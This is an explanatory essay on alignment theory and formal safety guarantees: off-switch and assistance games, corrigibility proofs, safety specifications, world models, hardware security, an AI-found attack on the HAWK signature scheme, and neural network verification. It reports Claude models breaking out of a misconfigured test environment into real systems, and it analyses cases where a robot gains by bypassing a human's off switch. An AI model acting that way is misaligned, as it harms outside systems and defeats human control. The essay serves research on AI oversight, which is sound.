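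The natural reply is that a machine that has really learned what we want *should* stop asking. In the example, the person gets 18, the most she could get. *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment* defends Russell's approach against the objection. In a comment on that post, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, explained why many researchers still find the objection troubling. Someone still has to design a way of learning values that gives the right answer once the machine has all the evidence. Many of them think this is very hard and had hoped that a machine's willingness to accept correction would spare them the work.

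So the objection is serious mainly because of the two before it. If the machine's starting beliefs leave out the truth, or people's behaviour can't reveal it, the machine will finish learning with the wrong answer and will no longer accept correction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is unsure which colour people like best but is determined to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.

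### More than one person

The theorem covers one person, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that she could stand for the whole human race. People disagree, and this can undo the result even if everyone is rational. Suppose the action is worth U to Ann, who holds the switch, with U between −40 and 60 as before, and is also worth 100 to her neighbour. The robot tries to maximise the total:

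    acting:          10 + 100 = 110
    waiting:         0.6 × (30 + 100) = 78

Ann presses the switch whenever the action would harm her, so a robot that cares about both her and her neighbour does better by bypassing her. If she weighed her neighbour's interests as the robot does, she would always allow the action and the conflict would disappear, but few people are that impartial.

Adding up people's rewards also requires a common scale. Multiplying someone's reward function by ten doesn't change what she does, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether her 40 counts for more than her neighbour's 100. This is harmless with one person, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, because the order of her preferences stays the same, but with two people the choice of scale can decide who gets their way. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentioned groups with competing objectives only as an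 interesting extension, and compared the problem to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people whose interests differ.

### When the machine knows more than we do

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, which seems especially doubtful when the AI is more capable than we are.

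Their main example is about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

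If the assistant always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best average they can get is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which requires the assistant to run the older code without asking and wait only when it has the newer code. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking her, even though she is rational and it shares her goals exactly.

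Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer to the person without loss if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. In between, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less often, and so can letting the two exchange short messages. Extra information never lowers the person's average reward. But it can be a problem if the off switch is meant to protect against errors in the assistant's goals, because the switch may be unavailable when those errors matter.

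In this example, the problem goes away if the assistant can tell her which code it has. She can then make every decision, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But a superintelligence might know far more than it could explain to anyone.

### Rewarding deference directly

In all these games, the machine defers because deferring serves the person's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead rewards deference for its own sake. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent is scored on five things, from most to least heavily weighted: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights differ so much that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait for approval.

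For a single decision, Nayebi proved that an agent that maximises the weighted total always waits, regardless of what it knows or how irrational the person is. This avoids both Garber's problem and the 31% threshold. If the agent learns the scores only approximately, the chance of a violation rises in proportion to the error.

An obedient machine can still do harm if people give it bad instructions, and Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. To guarantee benefit, the proof also assumes that the person shuts the agent down whenever she should expect it to do harm, and that shutdown isn't itself harmful on average.

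Nayebi extends the results to many decisions in a row, but only under severe conditions. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted scores' maximum sizes, where γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one round later. The smallest margin is no larger than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward ten rounds away would then count for less than one three-billionth as much as an immediate one, so the theorem covers only extremely short-sighted agents. The many-round guarantee of benefit is weaker still, because it requires even the worst safe step to be worth as much as the best possible step and allows no error.

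Engineers would also need reliable ways to measure the five scores. Nayebi says that existing measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), but that agents that work for hours will need much more data.

### From games to working assistants

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that needs exponentially less computation and no longer requires the person to be rational. Even so, most published games had about ten possible goals.

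Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant learns to predict both the plan and the player's next moves, then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does. When paired with a simulated player, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method never built more than about 7%.

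The assistant also helped real players, who rated it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating such a helper. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others. This is good evidence that the approach can work beyond toy problems, but it isn't a proof of benefit. The assistant only approximates the best strategy, and it depends on a model of how people play. Models that assumed nearly rational players predicted real ones badly, so the researchers used recordings of five people to build a better model.

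No company has publicly described a deployed assistant built as an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback the dominant method for training general assistants. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists other sources of training signals, including demonstrations and automatic checkers. A model trained on people's approval can gain by fooling them, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on what the person actually wants, even if she never notices that she didn't get it.

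Language models are moving a little closer to Russell's design. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the agent works out whether a clarifying question is worth asking. In its experiments, another language model plays the user and is told what the user is supposed to want. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes this kind of role-play as the usual way to simulate users when training assistants. One set of instructions tells the simulated user to avoid being too detailed, which real people don't need to be told. Real people also don't always know what they want before they start typing.

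## What a proof must assume about harm, people and the physical world

A robot that has learned what its owner wants still has to run on real hardware, in a house, among people who don't behave as any model predicts. A system that Dalrymple and colleagues would call guaranteed safe faces the same difficulty. Its guarantee is useful only if the specification captures what people mean, the world model is correct, and the machine and its surroundings match their description in the proof.

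### Writing down what counts as harm

A rule against collisions is easy to put into mathematics:

    at every moment t, for every object i:   distance(car, object i) > 0

The rule mentions only distances and times. Engineers routinely write requirements like this, and Dalrymple and colleagues give collision avoidance in robotics as an example. But no controller could satisfy the rule as it stands, because a car waiting at a red light can't stop another car from running into it. Rules can also conflict, as when a car has to cross a solid white line to avoid a child. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules, with a smaller set of core rules for a backup system to follow when the car meets a situation its model doesn't cover.

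A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. Ibuprofen, for example, is a sensible suggestion for most people with a headache, but it could injure someone with a stomach ulcer. People also disagree about what harm is, as they might if someone left a secure job for art school on a chatbot's advice and ended up poorer but happier.

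To verify that a chatbot never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful, people would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Even then, a chatbot that gave harmful advice because of mistaken beliefs about ulcers would pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to implement it:

| Level | What serves as the specification |
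|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | A formula in logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification that AI puts together from parts, all of which people have audited |
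| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

The collision rule belongs at level 3. A chatbot company can work at level 1 by having people rate answers, or at level 2 by writing rules in English for another AI to apply. For a formal rule against harmful advice, it would need either a network that has learned to recognise harm (level 4) or a written definition that covers every case (level 6). At level 4, someone might prove that the chatbot never sends an answer the network labels harmful, but that theorem would still be true if the network labelled answers badly.

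### Goodhart's law

A network's label is a proxy, something people can measure in place of what they care about. Proxies tend to stop being good measures when they become targets. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who introduced it in 1975.

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's draft answers are harmful, and that the network misses one harmful draft in a thousand. If the chatbot writes one draft per question and sends it if it passes, it sends a harmful answer about once in 100,000 questions. Now suppose it writes 500,000 drafts for each question and sends the most persuasive one that passes. Harmful drafts may well be the most persuasive, because they can promise anything. Then:

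    harmful drafts that pass, on average:   500,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 5
    chance that at least one passes:        1 − e^(−5) ≈ 99%

The network is exactly as accurate as before, but the chatbot now sends a harmful answer to nearly every question. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues say that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning or optimisation.

As a partial remedy, they require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely. A reward can always be higher, so an AI that maximises it never has a reason to stop. A specification that can be fully satisfied removes the pressure to keep doing more to satisfy the specification itself. But in the example, the network's check was already pass-or-fail. The pressure came from the chatbot's other goal, persuasion, and almost any useful system has a goal besides meeting its safety specification.

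Designers can also make the rule stricter than safety requires, for instance by insisting that an AI have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. Or they can try to learn the specification from people's behaviour, which brings back the problem that the same behaviour fits many different preferences. AI could help with the drafting by searching for cases where two candidate specifications give different verdicts, so that people can decide which verdict they meant.

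### Specifying the car instead of its eyes

A driverless car uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. Nobody can write a formula that separates the images containing a pedestrian from the rest, so nobody can define precisely what a correct network would do. In 2022, Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the framework, and his colleagues recommended that engineers specify the whole system instead. Engineers can state the rule that the car must not hit anyone in terms of positions on a road, without referring to pixels.

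From a rule for the whole car, engineers can work back to what each part has to do. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second, needs half a second to react, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared:

    distance while reacting:   20 × 0.5 = 10 metres
    distance while braking:    20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

So the network must report any stationary obstacle in the lane by the time it is 50 metres away. It can miss one at 200 metres, or mistake a dog for a sheep, without breaking the rule. Seshia's group also proposed ways for software to work out such requirements automatically.

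Nora Ammann, another co-author, describes an arrangement that requires still less. A sophisticated controller drives the car, while a simple backup controller can only bring it to a safe stop. Before each step, the car checks whether the backup could still stop it safely after the next two steps. If not, the backup takes over at once. The proof only has to show that the backup can always stop the car safely, however the sophisticated controller drives.

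Both methods still assume that the network sees the obstacle in time. They work partly because a car causes harm on a road, within a few seconds and a few dozen metres. For a chatbot, "the whole system" would include its readers and everyone they talk to afterwards.

### What the world model leaves out

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models too, again by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

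| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A black-box simulator that has learned from data |
| 2 | Causal models from machine learning, which people test against models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
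| 5 | Nothing; the specification holds in every possible world |

The lowest level, 0, and the highest, 5, both do without a world model. Nobody has stated the assumptions at level 0, while a level 5 guarantee needs none about the surroundings because it would hold in any surroundings. A proof that a program never requests a dose above 10 milligrams can be at level 5, but a proof about the patient can't. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby.

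At level 4, a "sound" model allows for everything that can happen, though it may also allow for things that can't. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature never reaches 50, even if it can't predict whether the temperature will be 20 or 45. Ammann stresses that a safety proof requires this kind of accuracy but not exactness.

A model can be useful without being sound. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hard to model, so the engineers represented it with three extra springs. The robot learned to beat most of the people it was meant to beat, but nobody had a certified limit on how much the springs' behavior could differ from the rubber's, which a proof would need.

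### People who may do anything within limits

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a highly accurate, easily interpreted model of human behaviour, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose a world model that specifies a set of actions each person might take, without predicting which they will take or how likely each is. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every action in the set, even the least likely.

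Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second with the same brakes as before, and ignore its reaction time. People near the road may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second:

    time the car needs to stop:           10 / 5 = 2 seconds
    farthest anyone can move meanwhile:   3 × 2 = 6 metres

If nobody is within 6 metres of the car's path, the car can stop before anyone gets in front of it, so the proof doesn't depend on predicting whether a particular child will chase a ball. But on an ordinary street people are often 2 metres away, and the car would have to slow to about 12 kilometres an hour to guarantee stopping before they reach its path. If the proof must also cover sprinters, who can run at 8 metres per second, the car would have to slow to 4.5 kilometres an hour, roughly walking pace.

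If a proof allows for a larger set of human movements, its guarantee covers more cases, but the car is less useful. If the set is too small, someone may run faster than it allows, and the guarantee will not cover them.

Physics at least limits how fast people can move, but a limit on what someone might do after reading a paragraph is much harder to state. If the proof allows for everything a reader could conceivably do, no paragraph counts as safe and the verifier will reject them all. If it allows only for what readers normally do, it doesn't cover an AI that is unusually good at persuading people, which is one of the cases people most want covered.

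Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if AI can predict the world that well, good enough world models must be possible. The argument has some force, but an attacker needs to predict much less than a defender. A proof that a house is secure must be correct about every window, even though a burglar needs to be right about only one. The AI's world model might also exist only in its weights, where nobody could audit it.

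### A machine that makes DNA

The sharpest argument about world models concerns Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesisers, which make DNA to order, should run only with a proof of safety. They also wanted AI for biochemical design to produce only what was "provably safe for humans".

Hatfield-Dodds objected in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argued that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would take a simulation of a whole body, running for years. He noted that in 2022 a leading group simulated a single cell for 20 minutes of its life, and chose an unusually simple cell to make that feasible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements to start from.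 Google's researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would take up more than a million petabytes.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had not meant the machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and engineers would prove something much simpler:

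    for every sequence s:   if the machine makes s, then s is on the list

This statement is about comparing strings of letters, so proving it requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. The list contains all the biology, and people could check it with existing methods.

That is a good answer to the objection about the machine, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the 2023 paper, whose wording justified the critics' reading. The theorem doesn't show that the permitted sequences are harmless, alone or in combination. The restriction would also hinder legitimate research, since a laboratory working on a new vaccine needs sequences that no board has seen.

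Dalrymple and colleagues go beyond a list by having an AI verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit, using a world model that relates the structure of molecules to disease. This requires knowledge of biology, but Ammann argues that it requires far less than Dickson supposed, because nobody has to predict the course of an illness. She suggests that one could rule out infection by showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. Such a test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious model.

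Her proposal answers the demand to simulate whole bodies, but it still needs a complete list of the relevant human proteins and a trustworthy limit on the error in each predicted interaction. It also covers only infection, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues' specification includes toxic substances. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current abilities.

### Hardware that keeps its promises

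Every proof about software assumes that the computer carries out the program. In particular, it assumes that a number in memory stays the same until the program changes it. Attacks that disturb neighbouring rows of memory cells break this assumption.

A single changed digit can be enough. Suppose the hospital pump stores its limit of 10 milligrams in binary, and a fault flips one digit:

    before:   00001010 = 10
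    after:    01001010 = 74

The verified program still compares each dose with the limit, and still does so correctly. It now allows 74 milligrams.

Tegmark and Omohundro respond by proposing *provably compliant hardware*, physical devices that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification. Engineers would start with simple parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, and prove from the physics of each part that it does its job and that any failure or tampering will be detected. They would then combine these parts into larger systems, using the proofs about the parts in the proof about the whole system.

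Tegmark and Omohundro want to combine this hardware with proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it obeys the rules, and the hardware checks the proof before running the program. They compare the result to a law of physics, saying that such a chip could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. Their other examples are a lock that opens only for the right key and a plane that will not fly into buildings.

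The comparison overstates what a proof about a chip can establish, because such a proof doesn't hold everywhere, as a law of physics does, but only for a model of the chip and the kinds of attack included in that model. Omohundro acknowledges that a defence against physical attacks requires a model of the device and a stated class of adversary. Before engineers discovered that reading one row of memory could disturb the next, they would have had no reason to include the effect in their model.

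There is also a partial answer to Dickson's question of how a buyer knows that a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests attaching a cryptographic signature, so that people can check that a proof belongs to a particular system and that nobody has altered it. The signature shows that somebody with the right key vouched for the machine, but not that the factory wired it correctly. Ammann agrees that people would also have to be able to trust the hardware.

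### A simulation with a way out

An ordinary assumption about a system's surroundings can fail, as a mistake in setting up some tests showed in the summer of 2026. Anthropic was testing the hacking abilities of its Claude models in environments it believed were sealed, and the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected an outside partner's test environment to the internet, and that models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

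Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, involving six runs. It later reported a fourth. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, and the models did not need to exploit an unknown software flaw to break out.

Anyone trying to prove that these tests could not harm outsiders would naturally have started by assuming that the environment had no outside connection. That assumption was false, so the proof would not have shown that the tests were safe, even if every other step were correct. A wrong setting also affects every run that uses it until somebody notices, so six runs in 141,006 shouldn't be treated as a low rate of random failure.

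This premise was easy to check. Anthropic later found the incidents by searching its records for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. A monitor could have stopped the incidents by looking for the same signs during the tests, or by trying to reach an outside address before the tests began. The models also had clues that their surroundings were real, and Anthropic judged in September that they had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly.

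### HAWK

Secure hardware needs a way to check that an instruction comes from its owner. Tegmark and Omohundro rely partly on digital signatures for this. A signer keeps a secret key and publishes a public key calculated from it. Others can use the public key to check signatures but should not be able to forge them.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that would resist quantum computers. Its secret key is, in essence, a table of whole numbers, B. Its public key, Q, comes from multiplying B by a copy of itself with rows and columns exchanged. A miniature version looks like this:

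    secret key B:            public key Q:

        2  1                     5  3
        1  1                     3  2

Computing Q from B takes a few multiplications. An attacker has to find a table that produces Q. Anyone can do this by trial and error in this example, but in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, the full table has 1,024 rows and columns. Finding such a table is a case of the *lattice isomorphism problem*, which requires recognising that two descriptions fit the same regular grid of points.

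HAWK came with a security proof. The scheme's specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), shows that anyone who could forge its signatures could also solve another problem about grids, the "one-more shortest vector problem". If that problem is hard, so is forgery, but as usual in cryptography, nobody has proved that it is hard. Nobody has proved that recovering the secret key is hard either, so the designers estimated the difficulty from experiments and the best attacks they knew.

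Then an AI found a better attack. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out how the attack works:

1. The numbers in HAWK's keys have a symmetry, a way of flipping certain signs that leaves the arithmetic intact. The attacker considers the table V that relates the secret key to its flipped version. The attacker doesn't know V, but can write down equations for it using only the public key.
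2. The solutions of these equations form a grid with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of the shortest steps between its points. A known algorithm finds those shortest steps.
3. Another known method turns V into a working secret key.

The hardest step in attacking HAWK-512 is now a search in 257 dimensions, down from the 452 its designers had expected. The number of operations in such a search grows exponentially with the dimension, so the estimate for recovering a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. For HAWK-1024 it fell from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Both computations are still impossible, but Straznickas and Weis recovered keys for HAWK-256, a small version published as a target for attackers, in a few hours on one server. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms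 for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

The proof that anyone who can forge HAWK signatures can solve the one-more problem still holds. The assumption about hardness was wrong, because recovering a key is easier than had been estimated. The failure was narrow, as *Beyond LWE* (2026) points out, since the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure in HAWK's keys and doesn't solve the lattice isomorphism problem in general. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, took the same view in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and said that the team had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency.

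The proof had given less protection than it might seem to. Bos and colleagues acknowledged that, at the key sizes they had chosen, the matching version of the one-more problem could be solved efficiently. Their theorem's assumption that this problem is hard was therefore already false for the scheme people would have used, and making it true would have required larger keys. They relied on the proof for confidence in the general design and on experiments for confidence in the key sizes. They had also had to change the definition of the one-more problem after other researchers found a trick that solved the original.

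People had good reason to suspect HAWK's security assumptions. In May the US standards institute, NIST, had called them "relatively novel" and asked for a better understanding of them, in a passage quoted in a forum discussion of the *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). The main evidence that HAWK was hard to break was that experts had tried for two years and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on who tried. In the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer writes that the attack combined well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics, and that too few people have studied such problems for anyone to be certain about them. The AI may not have been essential, since a person reached similar results later the same week, according to Leiden University.

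### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the framework moves the problem of safety into the world model and the specification, and Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, is right to reply that it at least makes the assumptions explicit. The move is worth making for the synthesiser, where it replaces a question about all of human biology with a list that a board can inspect line by line, and for the car, where the question becomes how fast people can run. For the chatbot, it replaces the question of whether advice is harmful with the question of what people will do after reading it, which is no easier.

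The two sides hardly disagree about chatbots. Dickson argued that nobody could prove a chatbot free of misinformation, because an answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, and because even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for systems that aren't chaotic and where the science is solid, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

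This concession strengthens another of Hatfield-Dodds's criticisms. He complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann does want to use the framework on AI that might be able to manipulate anyone who talks to it. She would contain such an AI so that nothing it produces reaches the world without passing the checks. That could work for an AI that designs a control program for a power station, but it leaves out most of what people now use AI for. Hatfield-Dodds also asked for a working demonstration, and a detailed reply to critics does not replace one.

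He is less convincing about monitoring. He thinks it is an excellent idea to watch a running system for signs that its model is wrong, but says this would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The guarantee was always conditional, though, and a monitor checks whether the conditions hold. Anthropic's tests needed such a check. His remark is fairer as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which makes the conditions easy to forget.

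Dickson doubted that AI would help in time. He thought it would get better at finding proofs but would help little with models of physics and biology, or with the measurements they need. AI's success in mathematics since then supports his first prediction and doesn't refute the second. A system that can prove a famous conjecture still can't deduce from first principles what is in a human cell, so somebody has to examine the cell.

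Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is that people can turn a question-answering tool into an agent. Suppose researchers build a powerful AI that only answers questions, and prove that its answers meet their specifications. Someone else can write a short loop that asks it for the best next action, carries that action out and asks again. Omohundro replies that this is why the checks belong in the infrastructure, in chips that won't run a program without a proof. He thinks this would be easier if dangerous AI needed enormous data centres, which governments can regulate, but he worries that models small enough for a phone may be able to do harm. If so, his plan would depend on governments controlling almost every capable chip in the world, including those people already own.

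## Proofs about a trained neural network

Omohundro's chips would run a program only if it came with a proof. If the program is a trained neural network, no one chose its individual weights for a reason, so a proof has to start from the weights themselves. This is possible once training stops, because the network is then a fixed formula, and a computer can calculate what it does to a whole range of inputs at once.

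### Putting a range of inputs through a network

The simplest networks to verify consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose the hospital pump uses two of them to turn a reading x, between 0 and 20, into a dose in milligrams:

    h₁ = max(0, x)
    h₂ = max(0, x − 10)
    dose = h₁ − h₂

The dose rises with the reading until it reaches 10 and then stays there, so the pump keeps to its limit of 10 milligrams. With two units we can see this at a glance. A method that also works on bigger networks is to track the lowest and highest value that each unit can take:

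    x      between 0 and 20
    h₁     between 0 and 20
    h₂     between 0 and 10
    dose   between 0 − 10 = −10 and 20 − 0 = 20

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove anything useful. A dose of 20 would need h₁ to be 20 while h₂ is 0, and no reading produces both. The intervals don't reflect that both units depend on the same x.

Splitting the readings into two cases helps:

    x from 0 to 10:    h₁ from 0 to 10,    h₂ = 0,            dose from 0 to 10
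    x from 10 to 20:   h₁ from 10 to 20,   h₂ from 0 to 10,   dose from 0 to 20

We have now proved the first case, but the bound for the second is still too loose. Cutting the second case again into pieces of width w gives an upper bound of 10 + w, so 100 pieces prove that the dose never exceeds 10.1, but no number of pieces proves that it never exceeds 10. A better proof uses the fact that neither unit's output is forced to zero in the second case, so the dose is x − (x − 10), which is exactly 10.

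Modern tools pass linear bounds through the network as well as numerical ones. Here one linear bound is enough, without any splitting. Since h₂ is never less than x − 10, the dose is never more than x − (x − 10) = 10. In a large network, each line only approximates what its unit does, and the errors build up from layer to layer, so the tools still have to split the problem into cases. If 300 units can each be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. A good verifier can settle huge batches of cases without checking each one.

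### Aircraft and photographs

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which adapted a standard method for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLUs and split a unit into cases only when necessary. They tried it on 45 small networks that advise a drone how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 units, takes five numbers such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One of the ten properties they checked was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

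Photographs are much harder, because the input is thousands of numbers instead of five. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found a way round this in 2019 with randomised smoothing, which treats the network as a black box. They add random noise to a photograph many times, run the network on every noisy copy, and let the copies vote on the label. If the winning label gets a share of at least p, then no change to the photograph shorter than R can alter the outcome of the vote:

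    R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the photograph's numbers, which each range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample, which makes the guarantee statistical, like the bound on a drug's side effects. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, R can't exceed about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Stronger noise raises that ceiling but makes the photographs harder to recognise. The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network, so anyone relying on it has to run the network thousands of times for each photograph.

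On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method labelled 49% of the test images correctly with a guarantee that no change to the pixels shorter than 0.5 would alter the label. A change of that length, spread evenly over a typical image, moves each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee doesn't cover a new photograph of the same object from another angle.

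### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly contest since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which had 13 tools and ended in Lisbon in July. In a typical task, a tool is given a network, a range of inputs and a rule for the outputs, and has to prove the rule or find an input that breaks it before time runs out. The contest still includes the aircraft networks, now with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

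The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the rule in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million weights. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place verifier in two months with Anthropic's Claude, which is some evidence that AI can speed up this field as well.

The 94% applies only to the competition's tasks. Competitors propose many of these and vote on which to include, so they have little reason to choose tasks they expect to fail. Some of the networks were also specially trained to be easier to verify, which tends to make them less accurate. One of them sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 84% of them right. For 66% of the photographs, a verifier could also prove that the answer stays right if every colour value changes by up to two steps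 out of 255. A similar network gets about 57% of the photographs right, and for about 35% there is a proof that covers changes of up to eight steps.

Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. They hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks proofs written in Lean. Most of the methods are also designed for exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. A network like the pump's, whose dose is exactly at the limit of 10, could therefore pass the proof and still output slightly more than 10 on a real chip. The organisers specified which software decides such cases, and they concede that different software might decide some of them differently.

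### Language models

The contest includes tasks about chatbot safety. In one set of 1,080 tasks, a small network with 128 hidden units sorts sentences, for instance to recognise medical questions that a chatbot should handle carefully. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof starts from that list, so it doesn't cover the language model. It shows that the small network gives the same label to everything inside a box drawn around a sentence and some of its paraphrases. A paraphrase that wasn't used to draw the box may fall outside it.

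In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which words it draws on, in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They wanted to prove that a head would keep giving most weight to the same word when the numbers representing the text changed slightly. For the version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, they could prove this in 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks showed that the property holds in at most 90.9% of cases.

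Such certificates can reveal differences between parts of a network that seemed to do the same job. Earlier researchers had labelled two attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 as spotting repeated names. For very small changes, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head on all 60 test sentences but the other on only one.

But the changes were tiny. By the researchers' own calibration, a typical one was 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even a single word with another. Beyond a model's first layer, their practical method also falls short of a proof, because it relies on a sampled estimate of an error term, multiplied by a safety factor as a sensible engineering margin.

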